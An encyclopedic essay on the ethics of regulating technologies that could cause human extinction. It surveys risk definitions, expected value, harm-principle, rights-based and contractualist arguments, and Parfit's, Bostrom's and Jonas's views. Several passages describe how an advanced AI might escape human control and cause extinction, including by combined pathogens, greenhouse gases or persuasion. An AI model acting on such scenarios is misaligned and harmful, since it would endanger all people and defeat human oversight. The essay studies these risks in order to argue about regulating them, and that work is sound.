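# Ethical justifications for regulating technologies that threaten human extinction

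## Which technologies could end humanity, and what a case for regulating them must show

Human extinction is the death of all human beings with no successors. A handful of technologies, some already built and some only proposed, might cause it. Governments could legally restrict what people research, build and sell to guard against this danger, which nobody has ever observed. Whether they may do so, and how far they may go, is a question for moral philosophy as much as for engineering or policy. Philosophers have long argued over when one person may expose another to danger, what people owe to later generations and when a state may coerce its citizens, and extinction raises all three questions together.

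### Extinction, global catastrophe and existential risk

A global catastrophe is an event that does serious damage to human well-being across the world, and most such events would leave survivors. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan, for example, could kill more than two billion people according to one model, but most of humanity would survive. There is no agreed threshold for a global catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review of the scientific literature, *Extinction of the human species* (2025), notes one proposal of ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage, and another of a tenth of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 per cent of humanity, so it meets the first threshold but not the second.

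Existential risk is broader than extinction risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, the usual source for the term, defined it in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) as a threat that "Earth-originating intelligent life" will die out early, or that it will survive but lose for good most of its chance of a worthwhile future. An existential catastrophe therefore need not kill anyone. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) gives the example, among others, of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world. Humanity would survive, but most future people would live badly.

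Lawmakers have used the term "existential risk" more narrowly. The United States Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, as quoted in The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024), limits it to outcomes "that would result in human extinction". Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) use the same definition in a RAND assessment prepared in response to the Act. An official American estimate of existential risk would therefore measure something different from an estimate by Bostrom's followers.

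The choice between "extinction" and "existential catastrophe" also matters to the case for regulation. Bostrom counts "permanent stagnation" as an existential catastrophe, in which humanity survives but never comes close to the greatest technological powers it could have. By that definition, a permanent worldwide ban might itself be the kind of catastrophe its supporters wanted to prevent. An argument based on extinction alone avoids this problem, but it doesn't cover a permanent dictatorship that humanity survives.

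The phrase "with no successors" excludes cases in which our descendants slowly evolve into another species, which could happen without anyone dying early. Greaves sees no catastrophe in such a replacement so long as the successors share the intelligence and sentience that make humans matter. Bostrom defines "humanity" more broadly, as Earth-originating intelligent life of any kind. Defining extinction in these ways does not settle whether anyone may kill the people now alive to make room for something else.

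*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects to this way of classifying disasters because Bostrom's scheme excludes genocide from existential risk by definition, since a genocide destroys one people while the species survives. This describes the scheme correctly. It would be a serious moral objection if the scheme ranked wrongs, but Bostrom presents it as a chart of how many people a disaster affects and how badly. The objection is stronger against those who derive public priorities directly from the chart.

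### The technologies and how likely they are to kill everyone

Natural hazards are a minor part of the concern about human extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on the survival record of the genus *Homo*, that the yearly chance of extinction from causes unrelated to human activity is below 1 in 870,000, but there is no comparable record for new technologies.

Four technologies come up most often as possible causes of human extinction. Nuclear weapons might kill everyone if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight for years and the resulting famine and wider collapse left no survivors. Engineered pathogens might do so if somebody released several highly lethal ones at once and they reached even communities that had isolated themselves. Mirror bacteria, a form of life built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in existing organisms, might spread across the planet if predators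 could not digest them and the immune systems of people, animals and plants failed to stop them. Advanced AI might cause extinction if people lost control of a system that could plan better than they could, and it reshaped the Earth's environment without regard for human survival. Particle colliders also appear in the literature, although the leading physical theories imply that they pose no such danger. ÓhÉigeartaigh adds that technologies not yet developed plausibly carry the greatest direct risk.

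In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American in 2025, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, described how his team tried to work out whether an AI could cause human extinction by any available means. They started from the hypothesis that it could not. They judged that firing all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would most likely leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. But they thought that a designed combination of pathogens could probably approach total lethality, and that a few hundred megatons of certain industrial greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable. They concluded that causing extinction would be "very hard" rather than "impossible" for an AI, which does not establish how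 likely it is.

Those who do offer probabilities disagree widely. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six, with advanced AI contributing most of it. A 2008 survey of specialists gave a 19 per cent chance of extinction by 2100. ÓhÉigeartaigh treats the two figures as similar, though Ord's also covers disasters that leave people alive. Ord puts the risk from engineered pathogens at 1 in 30, while Millett and Snyder-Beattie call full extinction from that source extremely unlikely. In a more recent survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extinction or something equally bad from AI, depending on how the surveyors framed the question. Such sensitivity to wording makes these figures weak evidence. Bostrom reports that estimates of 10 to 20 per cent are typical "among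 those who have examined the issue", but concedes that they rest heavily on subjective judgement. People who already feared the worst may also be more likely to examine the issue.

### What regulation can consist of

Regulation means binding public limits on a technology, and these limits vary widely in strictness. Safety standards, among the mildest, let an activity go ahead on conditions. In food toxicology, for example, regulators traditionally set the highest permitted human dose of a substance at one hundredth of the highest dose that did no visible harm to laboratory animals. Licensing requires developers to get an authority's permission before they start, as with a new medicine or a nuclear reactor. Liability rules let anyone proceed but make whoever causes damage pay for it afterwards. They are poorly suited to extinction risks because nobody would be left to sue or to pay.

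A moratorium suspends an activity for a period or until some condition is met, whereas a ban has no end date. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called on their colleagues to halt research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, but such a call becomes regulation only when public authorities make it binding. Treaties extend any of these limits across borders. The Biological Weapons Convention is the obvious model, but it also gives reason for caution, because leading states have run large biological weapons programmes in the past, and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it conceivable that some are doing so secretly now.

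A distinction from safety engineering helps in choosing among these forms of regulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) contrasts "inherent safety", which removes a hazard, with secondary prevention, which leaves the hazard in place and adds protection around it. Replacing a factory's flammable materials is an example of inherent safety, while buying fire extinguishers is secondary prevention. Engineers prefer removal because an unforeseen chain of events may set off any hazard that remains. The same reasoning favours a ban over a standard where a single failure would be fatal to everyone. However, it doesn't account for the benefits lost through a ban, which may be large because a technology may be harder to replace than a factory's solvent, which usually has a substitute.

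### Risk, uncertainty, ignorance and expected value

In ordinary speech, a risk is the possibility of something unwelcome, and the word has that meaning in "extinction risk". Decision theorists speak of a decision under risk only when the probabilities of the outcomes are known, as with a fair die. In a decision under uncertainty, people know the possible outcomes but do not know the probabilities, or do not know them reliably. For example, they may be able to say only that the chance of rain is between 0.1 and 0.4. Some writers use a third term, decision under ignorance, for cases in which nobody has any information about the probabilities.

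Outside casinos and textbooks, hardly any decision is strictly a decision under risk, with known probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, treating a real choice this way is a deliberate and often useful simplification. Its example of three safety valves shows how this can go wrong. If each valve has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, multiplication gives a one in a billion chance that all three fail. But if they are in the same hall, one fire can destroy all three, and the true probability may be far higher. Estimates for a technology that nobody has built yet are more prone to this kind of error than estimates for valves.

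Where probabilities are available, the standard method is to compare expected values. The expected value of a choice is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Take an invented technology that would save 10,000 lives in a year of use, and suppose that a year of use also carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive. Counting only lives saved and lost, the sum for one year is:

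(0.999999 × 10,000) − (0.000001 × 8,000,000,000) ≈ 10,000 − 8,000 = 2,000

The result is positive, so someone who goes by expected value alone should allow the technology. If the chance of disaster is instead two in a million, the expected loss doubles to 16,000, the sum is about minus 6,000, and the same person should forbid it. The decision depends on this difference, yet no scientist could tell a one-in-a-million danger from a two-in-a-million danger in a technology without a track record. Counting the people who would have been born later would strengthen the case against the technology, but whether they belong in the sum is disputed.

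Some philosophers would object to maximising expected value even if the numbers were exact. A 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies amounts to 0.001 expected deaths, while a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die amounts to 0.0005, so someone who strictly maximises expected value must choose the chance of fifty deaths. Many careful people would rather avoid the bigger disaster, and it is not obvious that they are irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four major challenges to the standard theory: infinite or unbounded value, goods that people cannot measure against one another, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. At least the last two arise whenever a government weighs a small and poorly known chance of extinction against an ordinary benefit.

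### What a defender of regulation has to show

Anyone who wants the state to restrict a dangerous technology must establish four things. Arguments in the literature tend to support one or two of them well and offer little support for the rest.

A defender of regulation must show that there is a moral reason to prevent human extinction. Perhaps there obviously is one, but its strength depends on whether and why extinction would be bad. Philosophers disagree about whether it would be bad only because of how it comes about, or also because of the lives and achievements that would never follow. Greaves notes that some think an early end to humanity would be a net gain once the suffering of other animals is counted.

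The reason must also warrant coercion. People have moral reasons to keep promises to friends and to give to charity, but few would want the police to enforce them. Vermeer, for example, accepts that AI could conceivably cause extinction but rejects shutting down AI development, because people care a great deal about its likely benefits and should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. The wishes of those who want the benefits do not obviously justify endangering those who object. Vermeer is also arguing against a complete shutdown, and a case for regulation that is too weak to justify a ban may still justify a standard or a licence. In the same article, he favours fewer nuclear weapons and restrictions on globe-heating chemicals.

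The case for regulation must also hold when the harm is unproven, because proof of extinction would come too late to be of use. Scientists guard mainly against false positives, or reporting effects that don't exist, but in practical decisions missing a real effect can matter more. If mechanics suspect a serious defect in an aircraft engine, the airline should ground the plane even though the engine may be sound. The precautionary principle, in its legal form, applies this reasoning to scientifically reasonable but inconclusive signs of danger to health or the environment. Halting a line of research is harder to justify than grounding a plane, because it may deprive patients of a cure rather than delay passengers by a day, and because regulators lack the long experience that mechanics have with engines.

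Lastly, the burdens must be shared fairly. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, observes that the risks industry and government create for whole societies tend to be involuntary, unlike those individuals take through what they eat. Hansson (2013) asks whether a person's consent justifies exposing them to a chance of harm, and what a fair distribution of risks would require. Calculating expected values does not settle these questions. Exposing one person to a 0.9 chance of death gives 0.9 expected deaths, while exposing each of a hundred people to a 0.01 chance gives 1.0, so the calculation favours concentrating the danger on one person. Risks can also be unfairly distributed between countries. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports the argument that a few nations of the Global North produce nuclear arsenals and advanced AI while people everywhere live with the danger. Restrictions can be unfair too. A worldwide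 ban might fall hardest on sick people whom the technology would have cured, or on poor countries that had hoped to grow rich by it.

Arguments for regulation can be sorted by their starting point into principle-based and needs-based arguments, though these labels are a convenience and do not name schools of philosophy. A principle-based argument starts from a general moral rule, such as the rule that nobody may impose a deadly risk on others without their consent, and applies it to the technology. A needs-based argument starts from what human beings must have in order to live and act at all, such as food, health and a habitable environment, and holds that a technology that could take these from everyone is properly subject to public control. The two can overlap, since a philosopher may base a right on a need, but they face different difficulties. A rule against imposing deadly risks readily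 explains why the state may use force, because anyone who breaks it wrongs somebody, but it also forbids ordinary activities such as driving through a town. An argument from needs explains why survival outweighs convenience or profit, but it less easily explains why one person's need gives another person a duty that the law may enforce.

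## The argument from rights and consent

John Stuart Mill's harm principle is the usual starting point for deciding when a state may use force against its citizens. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society may interfere with people against their will only to prevent harm to others, and not merely for those people's own good. The principle plainly allows a state to stop someone who intends to cause human extinction, even though Mill meant it as a defence of liberty and opponents of regulation still cite it. But hardly anyone intends extinction. Developers of dangerous technologies create only a risk of harm, and often nobody knows how large that risk is.

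### From harm to possible harm

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the harm principle normally applies only to harms that are involuntary, severe and probable, and it permits only proportionate measures against them. Extinction caused by a technology that its victims never accepted would be involuntary and severe, but in most cases nobody can show that it is probable. Jensen (2002) and Petrenko and McArthur (2011) therefore proposed extending the principle to harms that are merely plausible. Even in ordinary prevention, the worse a threat is, the less probable it has to be before the state may act. A fire inspector, for example, will close a crowded theatre because of a fault he would ignore in a garden shed. Petrenko and McArthur concluded that for very large harms, probability becomes almost irrelevant as long as the harm is scientifically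 plausible. Extinction would also be irreversible and impossible to compensate for fully, and Jensen argued that harms with either feature deserve special precaution.

Extinction may justify intervention at a lower probability than lesser harms do, but it does not follow that probability is "almost irrelevant". The required probability might fall to one in ten million, and a danger of one in a trillion would still be too small to justify intervention. Probability becomes completely irrelevant only if extinction is infinitely bad, which few people believe. If probabilities are ignored, the decision to intervene depends on what counts as scientifically plausible, and a state with a loose standard could forbid almost any research. The condition of proportionality would at least limit how strict the restrictions could be.

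According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John (2007) supported precaution on the related ground that a government's obligation not to harm its population overrides its weaker obligation to do good. On this view, a regulatory decision that causes harm is worse than one that forgoes a benefit. This argument is persuasive when the benefit is a cheaper consumer product, but less so when it is a cure, because the patients who die without it lose as much as anyone the technology might kill.

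### The argument step by step

The harm principle tells a state when it may intervene. Rights add that the people in danger have a claim to its protection. The argument from rights runs as follows:

1. Every person has a right that others not kill them.
2. Anyone who exposes another person to a serious chance of death without that person's consent wrongs them, unless there is a special justification.
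3. Whoever develops a technology that might cause human extinction exposes every living person to such a chance.
4. Many of these people cannot consent, and nobody could compensate them if the worst happened.
5. The state may use force to stop one person from wronging another in this way, so it may restrict the technology.

Few people would dispute the right not to be killed, although philosophers ground it differently. Alan Gewirth derived it from what anyone must have to act at all. Whether a given technology could kill everyone is a scientific question. The moral difficulties lie mostly in the claims about risk, consent and compensation.

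Consent often makes a dangerous act permissible. A researcher may give an experimental vaccine to a volunteer, who accepts the danger only for herself. Other people can stay out of the trial, but nobody can stay out of an extinction risk. Infants and people with severe dementia cannot consent to it. Developers have never asked most other adults, many of whom would refuse. A woman dying of a disease that the technology might cure may gladly accept the risk, but her consent authorises only the risk to her. A majority vote does not solve the problem, because losing a vote does not amount to agreeing to the result.

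However, a rule that required everyone's actual consent would give each person on Earth a veto, so a single objector could stop a bridge or a vaccination campaign. The argument is more plausible if it holds that developers who lack consent owe everyone a justification, which they may or may not be able to give.

Compensation is the other common way to make a danger acceptable. Nobody would be left to compensate after an extinction, but a developer could pay people in advance. American regulators commonly value preventing one statistical death at around ten million dollars, which makes a one-in-a-million risk of death worth about ten dollars. Paying everyone on Earth that amount would cost about 80 billion dollars, which the largest companies could afford. But a payment that people may not refuse is a forced sale, and the ten-dollar price is based on what people in a rich country will accept.

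### The problem of paralysis

Nearly everything people do puts somebody else in some danger. A careful driver may still kill a pedestrian. Klaus Steigleder, a philosopher who has tried to base an ethics of risk on rights, gives the example of a man who stumbles on a staircase, falls on the person below and kills her. If the right not to be killed includes a right not to be put at any risk of being killed, nobody may drive or use a staircase when others are on it. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, concede that rights-based risk ethics has a "problematic tendency to prohibit all risk impositions".

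The philosopher Simon Caney takes such a strict view of climate change. On the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, he holds that people must choose a course of action that would not violate human rights over one that plausibly might, however unlikely the violation, unless doing so would jeopardise their own rights. This principle works fairly well for Caney's own case, because he thinks that affluent people could cut their emissions without losing any right, while their emissions put the lives of the poor at risk. But it gives no guidance when both courses might violate rights. For example, a ban on experiments with dangerous pathogens might leave people to die of a disease that the experiments would have helped to cure.

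Steigleder and colleagues make a similar objection to Henry Shue, who argues that nobody may gamble on a climate catastrophe when the cost of avoiding it is acceptable. They reply that measures against global warming may themselves carry catastrophic risks, and that people then cannot avoid weighing one risk against another.

The simplest way to avoid forbidding almost every action is to say that very small risks violate no right. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick doubted that anyone could set such a threshold in a principled way. A threshold ignores how many people are in danger. If a one-in-a-million chance of killing a neighbour is too small to wrong her, then the same chance of killing everyone is too small to wrong any of them. It also ignores how many people are taking risks, so a thousand developers could each stay below the threshold while together creating a danger far above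 it.

Hansson presumes, without setting a cut-off, that everyone has a right not to face risks from other people's actions. Others may override this right only if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving can meet this condition. A woman who never drives still relies on ambulances and on the lorries that supply her local shop, so she gains from a practice that also endangers her. The practice as a whole must be a fair exchange, even if some journeys don't benefit her.

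A technology that might cause extinction would have trouble meeting Hansson's condition today. Its developers expect large profits, whereas a subsistence farmer faces the same danger and may never see any benefit. But regulators could change that, for instance by requiring a company to share its medicines or income. Hansson's condition therefore supports a strict licence more readily than a permanent ban, because it would allow even a very dangerous technology that benefited everyone enough.

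### Steigleder's criteria and the dispute over them

Steigleder's solution begins with the fact that everyone both takes risks and faces them. A ban on all risk imposition would protect people from one another, but it would violate their rights too, by preventing them from leading their own lives. So he weighs the burden a ban would place on the person who acts against the burden permission would place on the people in danger.

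This leads him to allow two kinds of risk. People may impose risks of minor harm, such as a scratch, provided they are not careless and do not endanger others for fun. They may also impose risks of death or serious injury if they can control those risks well enough that normally no one is harmed. A driver who follows the traffic rules in a sound car still imposes a small residual risk. Steigleder thinks this is permissible because a general permission to drive greatly expands what everyone can do, without disadvantaging any group that could be identified beforehand. A fatal accident usually kills one person or a few.

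Other risks of serious harm are forbidden in principle. Steigleder's main exception is for a practice or technology that protects everyone affected from greater risks of the same kind, when nothing else would do so as reliably. He thinks nuclear power may qualify if the world cannot avoid a climate catastrophe without it.

An extinction-threatening technology doesn't fit his description of a permissible residual risk, because its failure would kill everyone rather than a few people. Its developers also couldn't easily complain that a ban stops them from leading their lives. A driver who may impose no risk at all can scarcely leave home, but a laboratory that must abandon one line of research can take up another. The developers would have to rely on the exception and show that their technology prevents a greater danger than it creates. A scientist who wants to engineer a lethal virus to prepare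 a vaccine could at least try to show this, unlike someone who wants to build a more profitable product.

Lukas Meyer and Harald Stelzer, philosophers at the University of Graz, share Steigleder's starting point in individual rights but reject much of what he derives from it. They object above all to the priority he sometimes gives to the person who acts. He holds that nobody has to risk their life to save a drowning stranger, because such a duty would give the stranger a greater right to life than the rescuer. Meyer and Stelzer reply that if everyone has equal rights, people should judge a risk without favoring either those who impose it or those who face it.

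Meyer and Stelzer also doubt that anyone can separate creating new risks from managing old ones, because a policy that reduces one danger usually creates another. Steigleder accepts that rich people produce most of the residual risk from technology while the poor face it, but he does not think this undermines the general permission. Meyer and Stelzer are less willing to set aside who benefits, and want the assessment to include the actual effects on rich and poor.

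Their own method is to add up the possible rights violations under each option, weighted by probability and severity. Violations that would leave people unable to meet their basic needs count for more, though not infinitely more. When there are no firm probabilities, they recommend using the best available estimates. Steigleder distrusts such estimates for climate change and prefers to treat its potential catastrophes as uncertainties.

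The two approaches can disagree about extinction, as they do over the hypothetical technology described earlier, which would save 10,000 lives a year at a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. Steigleder would forbid it unless it also reduced some greater danger, because nobody has its worst outcome under control. Meyer and Stelzer would compare 10,000 deaths prevented with 8,000 expected deaths, which favours the technology. They give extra weight to losses that push people below the level of basic needs, but that weight applies to both sides, since the people the technology would save also stand to lose their lives. Meyer and Stelzer might still hesitate, because they treat low confidence in an estimate as a reason to abstain. Steigleder's view gives people firmer protection against the developer, but it would also allow 10,000 deaths a year that the technology would have prevented.

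### Justifying a risk to each person

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a different test in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On his view, an act is right if people can justify it to each person by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains that only personal reasons count as grounds for rejecting a principle. A person may complain about what an act does to her, but not about the total amount of good or harm in the world. Contractualists, as Scanlon's followers are called, do not add different people's complaints together. If doctors can either save Ann from a terminal illness or spare any number of other people a mild headache, the doctors must therefore save Ann, because no single person with a headache has a complaint as strong as hers.

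Contractualism seems promising for a defender of regulation, because it would not let small benefits to billions of consumers outweigh one person's death. But most technologies impose only a chance of death, and contractualists disagree about whether to judge a person's complaint before or after the outcome is known. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, argues for judging it before.

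His main example, as Rüger describes it, concerns a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child, independently, a 99.9 per cent chance of complete recovery and a 0.1 per cent chance of death, so about 1,000 children will die, but nobody knows which ones. A third saves 999,000 children and is certain to fail 1,000 others whose names the doctors already know.

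If contractualists judge complaints after the event, they must choose the vaccine that paralyses a leg, because some child will die under either alternative and a dead child's complaint is stronger than a paralysed one's. If they judge complaints beforehand, they discount each child's complaint by the probability of harm. A 0.1 per cent chance of death then gives a child a weaker complaint than certain paralysis does, so the doctors should use the vaccine with the unpredictable failures. The doctors should still reject the third vaccine, because the 1,000 named children face certain death.

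To support judging complaints before the event, Frick imagines that the doctors are choosing for one child alone. Suppose that a healthy life is worth 10 to Ann, a life with one paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The expected value of the risky vaccine for her is 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, so a doctor who cared only about Ann would choose it. The same is true of every other child. Whatever happens, the doctors can tell each family that they did what was best for that family's child on the information they had. Scanlon used to judge complaints after the event, but he has since changed his mind and credits an earlier version of Frick's article.

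*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes the choice between these positions as a dilemma. If people may object on the basis of actual outcomes, most public policy becomes hard to justify, because somebody usually dies as a result. If only expected outcomes count, it is unclear how contractualism differs from the cost-benefit analysis it was supposed to replace. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends judging complaints after the event, but admits that doing so seems to prohibit many valuable activities that most people find acceptable.

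Rüger argues against Frick's position with a case in which a villain puts 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. The villain will either shoot at one box, whose ordinary glass will not stop the bullet, or at the other 25, whose heavier glass will stop the bullets but leave the occupants disfigured. A life in full health is valued at 10 and a life with disfigurement at 9.5. If everyone can see that a woman named Zeta is in the box of ordinary glass, contractualists must save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being the one who would die. Each then has an expected value of about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the single box and about 9.52 if he shoots at the other 25, so Frick would have to let him kill the person in the single box. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should change what anyone owes that person.

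### One in a million for everyone

Suppose a technology imposes a one-in-a-million chance of death on each of eight billion people. If the risks are independent, the number of deaths will almost certainly be between 7,700 and 8,300. If the risks are perfectly linked, there is a one-in-a-million chance that all eight billion people die, and otherwise nobody does. The expected number of deaths is 8,000 in both cases.

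Each person's complaint beforehand is also the same in both cases. Someone with 40 years left to live loses one-millionth of them in expectation, or about 21 minutes. Frick's approach therefore treats a technology that kills a few thousand strangers the same as one that might cause human extinction. If either technology offered everyone an extra half-hour of healthy life, it would be in each person's interest, and each would have a weaker complaint if developers went ahead than if the state stopped them.

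Rüger's objection about the glass boxes doesn't apply to the linked risk, because either everyone will live or everyone will die. There is no hidden victim whose interests conflict with everyone else's, as there is with the vaccine, where somebody is going to die and we just don't know who. Frick's argument from the single child is therefore strongest for the linked risk, where its conclusion is also most alarming.

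The conclusion becomes worse if one identified patient will certainly die without the technology. Her complaint against a ban is a million times stronger than anyone else's complaint against permission. If nobody may add the other complaints together, developers may run a one-in-a-million risk of extinction to save her, even though the expected number of deaths from that risk is 8,000. A contractualist might answer that killing people is worse than failing to save them, but it is hard to believe it is a million times worse. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, supports judging complaints before the outcome is known in many cases, but allows that this may not be a complete ethics of risk.

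Contractualists who judge complaints after the event, and discount them by their probability, must object far more strongly to the scattered deaths than to the possible extinction, which is the wrong way round. If the risks are independent, someone will almost certainly die and have the strongest possible complaint. If the risks are linked, there is only a one-in-a-million chance that anyone will. Contractualists who refuse to discount must treat the two cases alike, and must also forbid driving, because it too could kill someone.

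In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes a compromise that counts both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live under. Everyone lives under the same risk in both cases, so this compromise also seems to make the independent risk worse. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* recommends discounting complaints by objective risk rather than by what people happen to know. For some technologies, this would make a complaint impossible to assess. The laws of physics may already determine whether a new machine would destroy the Earth. If so, the objective chance is either zero or one, and an estimate of "one in a million" only reflects the physicists' ignorance.

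Meyer and Stelzer add up possible rights violations, yet they too would find 8,000 expected deaths in each case, so the refusal to add complaints together does not fully explain these results. Anyone who thinks the linked risk is worse must either give extra weight to very large disasters or hold that extinction destroys something besides the lives of the people who die.

Some of this may be a personal loss. A teacher may care about the future of her school, and a speaker of a small language may want his grandchildren's generation to speak it. Scattered deaths would hardly affect these hopes, but extinction would end them all, so each person has a somewhat stronger complaint against the linked risk. Contractualists can accept this kind of complaint, but it may not explain what is wrong with extinction itself. Concern for one's family distinguishes the two cases less than one might expect,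 because a child has the same one-in-a-million chance of dying in both, and a parent is much more likely to survive and grieve if the risks are independent.

Survivors also matter practically, because after the first few deaths a government could withdraw the technology, punish a negligent company and make it support the victims' families. Extinction would rule all of this out, which is a reason to regulate the linked risk more strictly beforehand. Frick's followers, however, cannot easily cite the loss of compensation as a reason. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that judging complaints beforehand cannot explain why the victims of a risky but socially beneficial practice should receive compensation at all.

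A defender of regulation does not need to show that the linked risk is worse. A company whose product was going to kill 8,000 people without their consent would already face regulation almost everywhere. But road traffic kills more than a million people a year, and states permit it under rules because nearly everyone benefits from it. If rights are the only consideration, a one-in-a-million danger of extinction may warrant no stricter rules than road traffic does. The argument is much stronger for larger dangers. At one in a hundred, a person with 40 years left would lose nearly five months of expected life, and no doctor may impose such a risk on an unwilling patient for the benefit of others.

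## The argument from what extinction would destroy

Eight thousand scattered deaths would leave billions of survivors to have children and continue the work of the dead, while extinction would leave nobody. Rights alone give a state little reason to treat a risk of extinction differently from a risk of scattered deaths when the expected number of deaths is the same. But many philosophers think extinction would be far worse because it would also destroy humanity's future. If they are right, even a very small risk of extinction might justify a ban. Otherwise, defenders of regulation must rely on the interests of people now alive, which may still be enough to justify it.

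### Dying out and no longer existing

Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad to the extent that it made people suffer or die against their will. On an equivalence view, nothing else about it would be bad. Extinction would be the catastrophe with the most victims, and nobody would be left afterwards to be harmed by humanity's absence. On a further-loss view, extinction would also be bad because of what it would prevent, such as future lives, discoveries and works of art.

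If a plague's death toll were climbing towards eight billion, people with an equivalence view and people with a further-loss view would agree that every death made it worse. They would disagree about the death of the last survivor. Someone with an equivalence view would count it as one more death, while someone with a further-loss view would also count the loss of the whole future, which may matter more than all the earlier deaths.

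Suppose a machine far more intelligent than any human causes the extinction. It might kill everyone violently, with drones and engineered pathogens. On an equivalence view, this would be the worst mass killing possible. It might instead kill everyone instantly, without pain or warning. Whether that is bad on an equivalence view depends on whether death harms a person who never feels it coming. Epicurus thought it does not, though most philosophers disagree. Or the machine might persuade people, by honest argument, that having children is wrong, and the last person would die of old age some 120 years later. On an equivalence view, nothing about this outcome is bad. On a further-loss view, all three outcomes are disasters, and if the lost future is valuable enough, they are almost equally bad.

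The example of the machine that persuades people also shows why a further loss doesn't automatically justify coercion. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes", but few people would let the police force anyone to become a parent. Anyone who defends regulation by appealing to the lost future must therefore explain why the state may close a laboratory to protect that future but may not compel couples to have children. The obvious explanation is that the laboratory endangers people who never agreed to the danger, which is a return to the argument from rights.

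People who hold equivalence views can still count some harms that only extinction causes. In an ordinary disaster, the dying may take comfort in the survival of their children or their country. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that people who knew humanity was about to end would lose interest in much of what had given their lives value.

### Parfit's war and Bostrom's arithmetic

The best-known argument for a further loss comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the biggest difference between the first and second, but he thought the difference between the second and third was much bigger. With today's population, the second outcome would leave 80 million survivors. They could rebuild, and nearly all of human history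 might still lie ahead of them, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years.

Public opinion on Parfit's comparison depends on how people think about the future. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite a survey in which 23 per cent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Many people may not think about the future until prompted, but the last figure also suggests that agreement with Parfit depends on expecting the future to be much better than the present.

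Bostrom turned Parfit's comparison into a calculation. If the Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, then 10¹⁶ (ten thousand trillion) people are still to come. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom regards this as a cautious estimate, since it leaves out settlements in space and people who might exist as computer simulations. With those included, he has put the possible number of future lives at 10⁵⁸.

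Bostrom used such calculations to derive a rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb, because preventing catastrophe is not the only moral aim. The rule strongly supports moratoria. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying technological progress by more than ten million years, because the future he has in mind lasts billions of years.

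Counting future people changes how safe the hypothetical technology that saves 10,000 lives a year must be. If only people now alive count, a regulator who compares expected lives should allow it so long as its yearly chance of causing extinction is below about one in 800,000. If 10¹⁶ future people count too, the chance must be below one in a trillion. No scientist could show that a new technology is that safe. Nor could anyone show that a ban is that safe, because the banned technology might have prevented some other catastrophe. Under maxipok, a regulator should reject whichever course carries the greater risk, but when both risks are this small, the regulator cannot tell which course that is.

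Extinction would destroy humanity itself, as well as prevent future people from existing. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that some philosophers, including Frick, think humanity itself is valuable and that people have reason to conserve it, much as they might conserve an ancient forest. This view would give Frick a reason, which his contractualism doesn't supply, to treat a risk to everyone at once as worse than many separate risks. It also avoids relying on Bostrom's enormous numbers, but it leaves unclear how much present sacrifice conserving humanity is worth.

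### Jonas's imperative

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued for a duty to preserve humanity that does not rest on adding up future lives. In *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), he wrote that earlier moral philosophy took human existence for granted because nobody had the power to end it. Kant told people to act only on principles they could will as universal laws, but Jonas saw no contradiction in willing that humanity end, so he proposed a new imperative: "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." He addressed it to public policy rather than private conduct, since only collective action is likely to have such effects.

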